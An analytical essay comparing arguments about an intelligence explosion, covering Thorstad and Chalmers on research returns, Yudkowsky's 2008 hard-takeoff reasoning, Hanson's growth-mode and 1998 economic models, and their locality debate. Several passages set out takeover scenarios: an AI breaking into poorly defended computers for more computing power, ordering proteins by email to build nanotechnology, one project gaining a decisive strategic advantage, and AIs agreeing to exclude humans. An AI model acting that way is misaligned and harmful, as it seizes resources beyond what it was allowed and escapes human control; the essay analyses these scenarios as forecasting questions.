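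Thorstad's own figure for computer chips shows how this could work. He cites an eighteenfold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014, while chip capacity kept doubling about every two years. Over some 21 doublings, that means each one took about 14% more research effort than the last, which companies supplied by spending more. If each doubling had added more than 14% to the research effort, because AI researchers were running on the chips, progress would have sped up even as the problems got harder. But much of that effort was capital, which extra AI researchers don't automatically provide, and the 14% might not stay constant.

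The reply also assumes that more AI researchers would mean more research. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a co-author defended this with an imaginary researcher called Ava, arguing that copies of her could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hires more people has to settle for less and less talented ones. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with the same blind spots everywhere. Both effects seem likely. A few copies would probably add as much as a few new colleagues, but it is much harder to be confident that the millionth copy would.

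### Who has to prove what

Chalmers held that opponents have to say where the argument fails, and proponents have to show that no obstacle will prevent an intelligence explosion. He didn't claim to have shown this himself. He thought there was a reasonable initial case that some capacities would explode, and that the most likely obstacle was people or machines choosing not to continue.

Thorstad places the burden of proof on the hypothesis's proponents. Because he finds the hypothesis very improbable at the outset, he thinks they must do more than show that such growth is possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. Until they do, people should in his view have little confidence in it.

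Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers stated clearly but barely defended, is not a good reason to believe the strong claim of sustained acceleration through several orders of magnitude. But his objection to relying on local evidence applies to both sides, since returns measured over a limited range can't by themselves confirm or rule out an explosion. Falling productivity in drug research is evidence about AI research, but it doesn't show where returns fall too low to sustain acceleration, or whether that happens before or after machines far surpass people.

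How much evidence is needed also depends on what the conclusion is used for. In his reply, Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of an explosion within a century would justify having a hundred or so people think hard about it. Justifying that work takes much less evidence than justifying the belief that an explosion will happen. Thorstad, by contrast, argues that if rapid growth is improbable, arguments for urgent action against extinction from AI lose one of their main supports. How much this weakens those arguments depends on whether they needed the stronger claim that an explosion will happen.

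## Yudkowsky's 2008 case for rapid takeoff

In late 2008, two years before Chalmers published his thesis, Yudkowsky looked to history for evidence about returns to intelligence. He was debating Hanson on a blog about whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or hours instead of years or decades. Most critics doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that a single project could get so far ahead of everyone else.

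### History as a series of optimizers

Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you shuffle the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get anything that drives, so a process that reliably produces cars has a lot of optimization power. Natural selection has it too, since it produces wings and eyes that would practically never form by chance.

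In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky divides history according to what was doing the optimizing. For billions of years it was natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. Human brains came next, and they can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Other animals' brains had little lasting effect, because whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies.

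In both periods, the optimizer itself hardly changed. Natural selection produced butterflies and cats through much the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, apart from rare changes such as the origin of sex. People with brains like those of the first farmers invented writing, calculus and computers. Writing and science help people think better, but they don't redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be the first optimizer able to redesign itself completely.

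Yudkowsky split the speed of any optimization process into three parts: how many good improvements lie nearby, the resources available for the search (such as computing power or population size), and how efficiently the optimizer uses those resources. He allowed that more resources may help only a little. He guessed, without doing the math, that evolution speeds up only with the logarithm of population size, so a thousandfold increase from a thousand animals to a million would only double its speed.

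### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to come in jumps, and he used four concepts to explain why. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) covers the first three.

In a cascade, one development makes another possible. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. Farming also produced enough surplus food to support people who spent their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky suspected that something similar happened between apes and humans, with each mental improvement making the next more useful. Even a steady process can seem to leap forward when several improvements happen to lie close together.

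An insight makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Insights often lead to further insights, but nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful.

A cycle is more regular because its output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. When the team had finished the 57th layer and withdrawn the control rods, k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If k had been only slightly lower, at 0.9994, the reaction would have died away.

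Chain reactions with the same k can grow at very different speeds. Yudkowsky notes that a mass of plutonium with the Chicago reactor's k of 1.0006 can double its neutron output in a tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as the reactor, if its chain reaction doesn't have to wait for the slower neutrons. For AI, the constant a in the feedback equation similarly affects the speed of growth.

Recursion happens when an optimizer improves itself. A capable AI that writes a chess program is unchanged by the work. But if it finds a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can install the new method in itself and use its improved memory on the next problem.

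### Folding in

Yudkowsky's central argument concerns how recursion changes a growth curve, which he illustrates with a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If you spend the interest, after 50 years you have received $25,000 and still own the original bond. If you reinvest it at the same rate, you have about $115,000 in total. The bond and the interest rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from putting the output back into the investment.

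Yudkowsky replaces y = f(t), where a quantity depends on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where its growth rate depends on its current size. He calls this folding the curve in on itself. For the bond, the straight line y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential curve e^(mt).

He then applied the idea to history. Natural selection, under roughly constant pressure, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains then stayed roughly the same while improving technology exponentially or a little faster. When an AI does AI research, the technology is also the researcher, so each improvement to the technology also improves the researcher. He thought it a mistake to extend past trends into a future with such an AI, because that future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not.

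This is a good reason to expect a different curve, but its shape depends on the curve being folded. If ability rises linearly with research time when the researchers stay the same, folding makes the rise exponential. If it already rises exponentially, folding sends it to infinity in a finite time. So it matters a lot whether human progress has been exponential. Yudkowsky admitted in a postscript that, for knowledge, this was more complicated than he had made it sound. He was more confident about the growth of production, but much of that growth came from more people and more machines rather than from the same researchers getting further each year.

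### Chip designers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's simplest worked example, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), is about Moore's Law, the tendency of computing power to double about every 18 months. A commenter had argued that this process must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky proposed a test: change the engineers' computers and see how much their progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had computers from 2018, the next doubling would take perhaps 17 months instead of 18, which would make the feedback loop very weak.

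A former Intel engineer replied that the loop was much stronger. Chip designers depend on physical simulations, and he estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he assumed no speedup in developing manufacturing processes, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip. Much of that development requires physical experiments. Yudkowsky had underestimated the feedback in design, but a slow step elsewhere can still hold back the whole cycle.

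For a strong loop, Yudkowsky imagines that the engineers are software running on the chips they design. Each doubling still takes them 18 months of their own time. The first takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9, the third 4.5 and the fourth 2.25. The tenth takes about a day. Because these times add up to 36 months if the series continues forever, the total never exceeds that, however many doublings there are.

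The same idea as an equation uses y for the time that the researchers have experienced and t for calendar time. In suitable units, Moore's Law says that computing speed is e^y. Since the researchers run on the computers, their own time passes at that speed:

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. Computing speed is then 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C, after about 26 months. The earlier figure was 36 months because it assumed that the researchers speed up only after each doubling, whereas in this equation they speed up continuously. Computing speed follows the feedback equation dI/dt = a × I^m in the explosive case m = 2.

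Yudkowsky used this example to show how much more a strong loop changes a growth curve than a one-time improvement does. He did not offer it as a forecast. He called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and pointed out that nobody can do infinite computation in a finite time. He also thought it missed the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion, since the researchers in the example get faster but not smarter.

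Its most generous assumption is that everything else, including factories, robots, sensors and customers, speeds up as much as the engineers do. If 3 of the original 18 months were instead spent waiting for equipment that never gets faster, the doublings would take 18, 10.5 and 6.75 months, with later ones approaching 3 months each. Ten doublings would take five years, and speed would never become infinite. Growth would still be extremely fast, but it would be ordinary exponential growth with a shorter doubling time, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought would not happen.

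A temporary slowdown in research matters much less. Yudkowsky considers a ten-year period in which the researchers make no progress. If they are already running 64 times as fast as people, the ten years pass in about eight weeks.

### Why he expected a stall or an explosion

Yudkowsky did not think every self-improving program would take off. One of his examples is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. Suppose it first makes itself 20% faster, and the extra speed then lets it find further improvements, with each round adding a fifth as much as the one before. Its total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%. Another example is EURISKO, an AI that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It solved problems using rules of thumb, which it could also apply to revising the rules themselves. It became champion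 at a war game called Traveller, but its improvements to itself soon ran out.

He thought that an AI would similarly depend on its programmers for progress until its improvements became large enough to trigger further ones. After that, he expected an intelligence explosion. Progress would continue at a pace that people would find normal only if improvements became harder at just the right rate to offset the AI's growing ability. He called this condition the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought that an AI was very unlikely to meet it.

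The chip example can show how narrow the keyhole is. Let each doubling of speed require more of the researchers' own time than the last, starting from 18 months:

| Researcher time each doubling needs | Calendar time for ten doublings | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| the same as the last | 3 years | speed becomes infinite after 3 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 5.7 years | speed becomes infinite after 6 years |
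| 1.9 times the last | 12 years | speed becomes infinite after 30 years |
| 2 times the last | 15 years | a doubling every 18 months forever |
| 2.1 times the last | 19 years | each doubling takes longer |
| 3 times the last | 170 years | each doubling takes much longer |

Yudkowsky is right about the long run, since only a factor of exactly 2 gives steady growth forever. But ten doublings already make the researchers about a thousand times faster, and those doublings take 12 years with a factor of 1.9 and 19 years with a factor of 2.1. People living through either takeoff would probably call it gradual. The keyhole, the range of factors that gives a gradual takeoff, is therefore wider than it looks, because a takeoff only has to stay gradual until it reaches superhuman ability.

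The history of computer chips supports Yudkowsky's case here. Thorstad's figures implied that research effort rose by 14% per doubling, a factor of only 1.14. At that rate, ten doublings would take about three and a half years if all of the effort sped up along with the chips.

Yudkowsky also listed outcomes that his analysis rules out, which makes his claim easier to test. He predicted that an AI would not improve itself from a low level to that of a very smart human and then stop. He also predicted that programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly past the level of the smartest humans without it coming to understand its own workings and undergoing an intelligence explosion. He allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability if it couldn't redesign itself and already used a great deal of hardware. He thought this less likely and said that it would count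 against him to some degree.

So far, events have most closely followed this less likely path. People still direct AI research, the leading systems run on enormous numbers of chips, and AI's share of the work has grown over several years instead of weeks. But this doesn't refute his main prediction, which is about what happens once an AI can do its programmers' research.

### The evidence from human evolution

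Yudkowsky argued that the evolution of the human brain shows no sign, up to the human level, of the sharp rise in difficulty that would prevent an intelligence explosion. If each further step had been ten times harder than the last, *Homo sapiens* would have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*, but it did not. The human brain is also only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times.

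Yudkowsky concluded that natural selection's returns did not diminish on the way to human intelligence, and probably increased slightly. He was responding to people who said that an AI might need exponentially more work for each equal step in intelligence.

The argument is some evidence against that extreme claim, but it can't be used to measure the returns. Nobody knows whether the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus* was as large as the one that followed, because there is no scale for comparing them. Selection pressure on brains may not have been constant either. Yudkowsky suggested that selection for brain genes had become stronger in the human line, and stronger selection could have hidden an increase in the difficulty of improving brains. There is also an observation selection effect, since only a species whose ancestors' brains kept improving could ask the question.

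More importantly, natural selection tries small random changes, whereas an AI researcher looks for good ideas on purpose. Yudkowsky mentioned that returns might increase for evolution but diminish for an intelligent designer. He treated this as a small loophole, but it looks larger, because a designer can find the easy improvements quickly and then have only hard ones left, while evolution may leave easy improvements untouched for millions of years.

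Yudkowsky's argument was stronger when he asked why difficulty should suddenly rise at the human level. But neither this question nor Chalmers's similar point about evolution rules out a gradual rise.

### Where the weeks and hours come from

Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours for takeoff depends on several sources of speed besides folding. The folding argument doesn't establish so short a timescale by itself, since the first doubling in the chip example takes 18 months.

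Yudkowsky's main route to a rapid takeoff is a sudden gain in hardware. He imagines an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet or finding a legal way to rent a huge number of them. He supposes that this might make its search for improvements only ten times faster, which would cut the fifty years to five. Each improvement would also run on far more hardware, so it may lead to more improvements than before, and that could turn a stalled AI into a self-sustaining one. But to cut five years to a few weeks, the later improvements would have to make the AI about a hundred times faster again, and he doesn't estimate their size.

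He also noted that computer processors ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that a well-designed AI could think much faster than people on a fairly modest set of computers. He expected an especially large jump when an AI became able to do AI theory, so that it could rewrite the standard textbook as well as its own code. These are plausible reasons to expect sudden progress, but how much faster progress would be depends on facts about AI design that nobody knew in 2008.

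Yudkowsky acknowledged most of what he could not measure. He said that self-improvement has no common unit comparable to neutrons in a reactor, because every discovery is different and an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He didn't propose an exponent, and he doubted that anyone could solve equations like his to describe a real self-improving AI, because he expected too many bottlenecks, lucky finds and sudden insights. But he said almost nothing about how long experiments would take, beyond remarking that people probably don't use the data they already have efficiently.

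For these reasons, Yudkowsky said in the posts he and Hanson collected that he would stick to qualitative predictions. But "weeks or hours" is a quantitative prediction. Someone could accept all of his reasons for expecting jumps and still think that takeoff would last ten years. His evidence supports acceleration much better than it supports a timescale of weeks or hours. In 2013 he took up the problem of measuring returns again.

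### The same gain from every doubling

Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's takeoff would be gradual only if the difficulty of further improvement happened to rise at the right rate. In 2010, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that it might, because each doubling of resources usually brings roughly the same gain in capability. Adding half a megabyte of memory to a computer in the 1980s had felt about as useful as adding 2,048 megabytes about twenty years later, because each upgrade doubled the total. The critic also cited chess and Go programs, as Thorstad later did, along with rockets, the time people spend writing software and the size of animal brains.

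This pattern alone would slow an explosion, but progress would still accelerate. Suppose the chip designers' research speed rises by the same amount with every doubling of computing power, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, instead of doubling each time. The first four doublings then take 18, 9, 6 and 4.5 months. Speed never becomes infinite, but ten doublings take only about four and a half years.

The critic's other, stronger objection is that designing each generation of chips in the same amount of time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last. If computing power limits the work, difficulty doubles whenever ability does, and chips keep improving every 18 months. This is the factor of 2 in the table above, and it would no longer be a coincidence, since designers might take on as much complexity as their computers can handle. However, the critic gave no measurements showing that the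 two doublings match, and even a factor of 1.5 would lead to an explosion.

Human evolution seems to break the pattern, since a brain only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's produced language, science and cities. The critic argued that chimpanzees already had highly developed vision, movement and social reasoning but could not use symbols, and that adding this one ability made all the others far more useful. The critic thought AI had no comparable gap, because researchers had worked on every promising ability at once.

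Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the objection in 2008. He accepted that a simple algorithm gains little from large increases in computing power, and gave the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves, while Garry Kasparov searched far fewer and relied on his understanding of the game. Yudkowsky expected an AI that improved its own algorithms to become more like Kasparov and gain more from each additional computer.

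Better algorithms can beat the trend. In 1977, the publishers of a 129-digit number estimated that splitting it into its prime factors would take quadrillions of years. A team did it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found much faster methods. But people have to find such algorithms first, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much harder it is to discover the next better program. The critic's chess ratings only measure how a program's play changes when it gets more computing power.

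## Hanson's reply: past growth, untested concepts and locality

In their collected posts, Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter more than almost anything before it. But he thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-programmed AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

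Hanson thought the world economy might one day double every month, or even every week, but he expected the whole economy to share in that growth.

### Growth modes

Hanson preferred the outside view, which means forecasting an event from the record of similar events instead of from a theory of how it will work. He used the record of growth in the whole economy. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he argues that this growth should be smooth, because an economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one barely changes the total. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but it also speeds up as a larger economy explores more ideas at once.

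For long stretches these two forces seem to have roughly balanced, so that population or output doubled at fairly regular intervals. On rare occasions the interval suddenly became much shorter. Hanson called each stretch a growth mode:

| Growth mode | Began about | What doubled | Doubling time | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | brain size | 37 million years | unknown |
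| Hunting | 2 million years ago | human population | 250,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | farming population | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | world output | 15 years | 60 times |

The figure of 37 million years follows from Hanson's count of 16 doublings in brain size before humans appeared. He considered that era much more speculative than the later ones.

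Hanson wrote that if the next jump resembles the last two, the economy will soon double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). If the transition were as gradual, relative to its era, as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Hunting lasted about nine doublings and farming seven, while industry had already had ten, so by that count the next jump was overdue.

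The forecast's main attraction is that it requires no assumption about returns to intelligence. Its weakness is that it rests on two reasonably well-documented jumps, which don't rule out a third jump of 10 times or 1,000 times. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the chance of a break at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's forecast stayed the same whatever caused the next jump. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. He thought a machine that redesigns itself and thinks millions of times faster than people should have a very different effect, yet Hanson's doubling time of about a month covered both cases. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over inventions he couldn't foresee, and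 that he didn't claim they would all have the same effect.

Hanson also argued that history didn't fit Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had said that history speeds up when something improves the optimizer. Hanson took this to mean that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and that the smaller jumps should coincide with aids to thinking such as writing and science. But the jumps to humans, to farming and to industry were of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it didn't help them farm much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that those societies lacked a network of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

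Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his remarks, and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why, if changes of this kind hadn't caused the past speedups, anyone should expect one to cause the next. Yudkowsky could say that no earlier change had let an optimizer redesign itself completely, so the past doesn't test his theory. This defense is fair, but it leaves the theory with little historical support.

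### Testing concepts on familiar cases

In the post *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson turned this complaint into a rule. Inventing concepts is easy, so people should show that a new one explains things they know well before applying it to things they know little about. If a physicist proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids in the distant universe, other physicists will want to find or make some nearby before they believe in it. Hanson thought that thousands of researchers had tested economists' ideas about innovation and growth in this way over decades, but that nobody had done the same for Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization and recursion.

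Hanson's favorite familiar case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and keep going. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had picked the most powerful technology of the century, understood its potential earlier than almost anyone, and used it to improve itself. Yet his team never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. Useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

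Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". A mouse helps an engineer work, but the engineer who designs the next mouse has the same brain as before. The Engelbart case is therefore good evidence about weak feedback loops, and Yudkowsky would classify it as one. It also shows how much of a tool's value can come from people outside the team that invented it, which he tended to pass over.

Yudkowsky's best answer to Hanson's rule of using only tested concepts was to ask how it would have worked before humans existed. An observer who used only concepts tested on the animals then alive would have had a hard time predicting cities. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. So the rule is a good reason for low confidence in an untested theory, but a forecaster who follows it can still fail to predict something new.

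### One number for every kind of mind

In another post, *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson listed the parts of Yudkowsky's scenario that he couldn't accept. The hardest for him to accept was the speed. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling its ability every hour. Hanson objected that this was far faster than any earlier growth, and that a week was much shorter than one team's usual lead over another or the time rivals need to react.

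Hanson later estimated how much an AI would have to improve to go from far less capable than one person to able to overpower all of the world's nearly ten billion people. He guessed more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, which is one every three hours for a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected programmers to spend some years getting an AI to the critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude, or 7 to 20 doublings, before it could build advanced nanotechnology, and would keep improving after that. He added that a two-year takeoff would be enough for his argument, and that is a much easier claim to defend than a takeoff of weeks or hours.

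Hanson also asked whether a single "smarts" parameter can summarize most of what diverse AIs can do. His doubt applies to the feedback equation, because I is such a parameter. Suppose that AI research draws equally on four skills: writing code, designing experiments, choosing problems and interpreting results. If research ability is the fourth root of the four skills multiplied together, an AI that becomes ten times better at writing code becomes only 1.8 times better at research. If research ability is instead limited by one of the other skills, the AI becomes no better at research. The feedback equation leaves this out because its single parameter makes all four skills rise together, so the whole tenfold gain feeds back into research.

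Yudkowsky thought that an AI would acquire the important abilities together. He argued that a human skill comes from many mental parts working on each other's output, so an AI that could do biology research as people do it would be able to learn many other jobs too. He compared expecting one ability without the others to expecting an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. Today's leading AI systems largely support his view, since the same model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a contract. But they are much better at some of these tasks than at others, so it still matters which abilities a measure of progress includes.

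This stemmed from a disagreement about what a mind is mostly made of. Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the huge stock of smaller things it has learned. If architecture matters most, a few brilliant insights could transform an AI. Hanson supposed there were twenty such insights, each making the system twice as effective and just able to find the next. Together they would multiply its ability by about a million, which by his estimate was still far from enough. He thought AI research kept producing variations on the same few designs, and that its systems had too little content.

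Yudkowsky pointed to the brain's many visible flaws. He thought people spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that fixing this alone could make the thinking part of science a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. He was right that a list of flaws shows there is room for improvement but not how hard the improvements are to find, and the returns to intelligence depend on that difficulty.

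### The 1998 growth model

Hanson also thought Yudkowsky's growth equations left out too much. He wrote that dozens of factors usually speed each other up, but the total almost always grows at a steady exponential rate. A model that includes only two of those factors and ignores diminishing returns can show growth rising to infinity.

His own equations were ten years old by then. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), starts from a standard model of economic output:

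Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. The exponents are elasticities, so with α = 0.25, 1% more labor yields about 0.25% more output. Hanson set β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02.

He then split labor into L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is the labor of machines that can replace people. At first such machines cost too much, so U is zero. Once they are cheap enough, investors build as many as the economy can use.

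Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. Without machine workers, the economy's growth rate is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

When machines take over the work, labor's 0.25 no longer goes with slow population growth. It goes with the rapid fall in computer prices:

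(1 + 0.27 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The numerator becomes five times as large because the workforce gets cheaper as quickly as computers do. The denominator roughly halves because the economy can use its output to produce machine workers, but not people, so more growth feeds back into growth. Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Hanson tried several variations:

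| Assumption | World output doubles every |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
| A fifth of labor's share stays with people | 27 months |
| Output responds 20% more strongly to the inputs | less than 6 months |
| Technology improves with experience, and machines take 3.6% of labor's share | 13 months |
| Technology improves with experience, and machines take 4% of labor's share | no fixed time, since growth keeps accelerating |

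The last two rows stand out. In most of the paper, Hanson assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. When he let it improve with production experience, machines had to take over only 4% of labor's share to push the economy from steady growth into runaway growth. He didn't build his case on this version. He explained on a mailing list in October 1998 that he had used fixed rates so that nobody could accuse him of having "cooked" the speedup.

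Hanson had modeled returns, but for a different process from the one Yudkowsky had in mind. His model describes how output responds when workers become cheap to make. In L = H + U, a machine worker simply adds to the supply of human labor. Machines can become cheaper and more numerous, but they never think of anything a person couldn't. Hanson's magazine article presents this as a strength, noting that rapid growth needs only machines that do most mental work as well as people do. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that the paper doesn't try to model an agent smarter than any human, or whether such an agent could invent still smarter ones.

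Yudkowsky had argued in the debate that adding more minds is a poor substitute for better minds or more time. Four chimpanzees don't equal one human, he said, although their brains together are about as large as one human's, and ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years. Hanson's equations dealt only with the effect of adding more minds.

Hanson replied that every useful model leaves out nearly everything, so a modeler who leaves something out need not think it negligible. Physicists, for example, assume frictionless surfaces without believing they exist. An omission matters only if it misleads. He added that economists already have detailed models of products that improve, and that parts of minds could be products too. He and Yudkowsky were arguing about how easily people or machines could improve those parts, and how much difference it would make.

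Yudkowsky replied that this omission makes the forecast too slow. AIs could expand their own brains and redesign their own software, and he expected much steeper gains from that than from extra workers or even faster ones. He also thought his example of chip designers who run on their own chips was at least as well grounded in tested concepts as Hanson's paper, since nobody had observed an economy of machine workers either.

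Yudkowsky is right about the direction of this error, since better machine workers at the same price could hardly slow Hanson's economy down. But other simplifications in the paper overstate growth. In its model, new capital is ready for use the moment someone pays for it and never wears out, whereas a real chip factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky also had no estimate of how much growth smarter workers would add.

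### Why one project would outgrow the world

Near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He could imagine the AI industry as a whole growing very quickly, but found it much harder to imagine one project leaving all the others behind.

Hanson again argued from history. The first form of life on Earth to succeed seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, and early humans displaced their closest relatives. Farmers had a smaller advantage over their neighbors. He later wrote that farming spread about half by farmers moving into new land and half by their neighbors copying them. The regions that industrialized first gained a still smaller advantage. Hanson thought the main reason was that information had come to leak more easily to rivals. French manufacturers could copy British machines, for example, whereas chimpanzees had been unable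 to copy human language.

He expected the same with emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains and were the machines he thought most likely to come first. News of a working em would attract enormous investment, and he couldn't see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead. Its owners would soon want to sell ems, even at the risk of more leaks. They would also depend on suppliers, customers and regulators, who would all share in the gains.

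Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought the first project could do more with its ems than this suggests. Once an em costs less to run than an engineer's salary, the project can stop hiring and run millions of copies of its best engineers, who then make ems cheaper still. Copies of one loyal person might also keep secrets better than a normal staff. Hanson objected that being rich doesn't make a company better at finding new ways to get rich, since everyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would be getting its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". The leader has that advantage only while nobody else knows how to make cheap ems, so the dispute again depends on how long it can keep the method secret.

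Yudkowsky had a technical reason to expect local growth from AIs that people program directly. In 2008, every ambitious AI project used a different design, and he thought it would be very hard to move knowledge or improvements from one to another. Even if two AIs had the same code, once each had formed its own concept of an apple, they would in effect be thinking in different languages. An AI that improved itself would therefore keep the benefit to itself. Hanson replied that most new technologies start out in many different forms and then settle on a standard, after which sharing becomes easy. He added that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that build on each other's work.

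Yudkowsky compared the two outcomes in his 2013 report. In an "intelligence combustion", no single AI matters much next to an economy of seven billion people. AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up until the economy doubles in between a month and a year, which gives people some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it. The "intelligence explosion" is the hard takeoff he had described in 2008, in which one AI improves itself without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. The AI then works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build its own nanotechnology. Specialized AI has since learned to predict most protein structures without any takeoff.

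In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom connected locality to the speed of takeoff. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project take complete control of the world. If takeoff lasts only hours or days, the leading project will probably finish before another begins, whereas a takeoff lasting decades would give others time to catch up.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose two projects grow at the same steady rate and one is six months ahead. How much more capable the leader is depends on how often capability doubles:

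| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage if nothing leaks | Leader's advantage if rivals can copy everything after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.26 times | 1.04 times |
| month | 64 times | 2 times |
| week | 67 million times | 20 times |

A six-month lead can mean a slightly better product or an overwhelming advantage, depending on the growth rate. Hanson expected the whole economy to double every week to month. A single project that could grow that fast on its own, in secret, would be far ahead of a rival that started six months later. His case against a local takeoff therefore depends on leaks and on every project needing things that only the rest of the economy can supply, rather than on slow growth.

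Secrecy also matters in a slower takeoff. Hanson pointed out that if an AI took two years to take off and people noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but had been done before.

Yudkowsky didn't think people would be safe even if Hanson was right about locality. He thought AIs that kept pace with each other could still leave humans far behind, and could then agree among themselves to exclude them. Hanson expected AIs to respect human property because they would need the same legal institutions to keep peace with one another. This dispute is about how AIs would cooperate, and neither man's view of returns to intelligence settles it.

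### The 2011 debate and the score since

In June 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had, and Hanson argued against it.

Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team's AI becomes able to reprogram itself. He argued that a powerful mind could have a compact design, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and he took at least 90% of it to be junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because it has so much in it. He argued that a machine in a basement would start far behind the rest of the world and would somehow have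 to acquire what people already know. But he granted there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right, and said he was glad someone was working on it.

Modern AI partly fits both views. The program that trains a language model is short, as Yudkowsky's argument about the genome would suggest, but most of the model's knowledge comes from an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson said in 2008 that AI builders would need to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which describes well what they later did.

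After the debate, Hanson restated in writing his view that new architectures had contributed little to recent successes in AI, and that these successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He wrote that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast content and computing resources.

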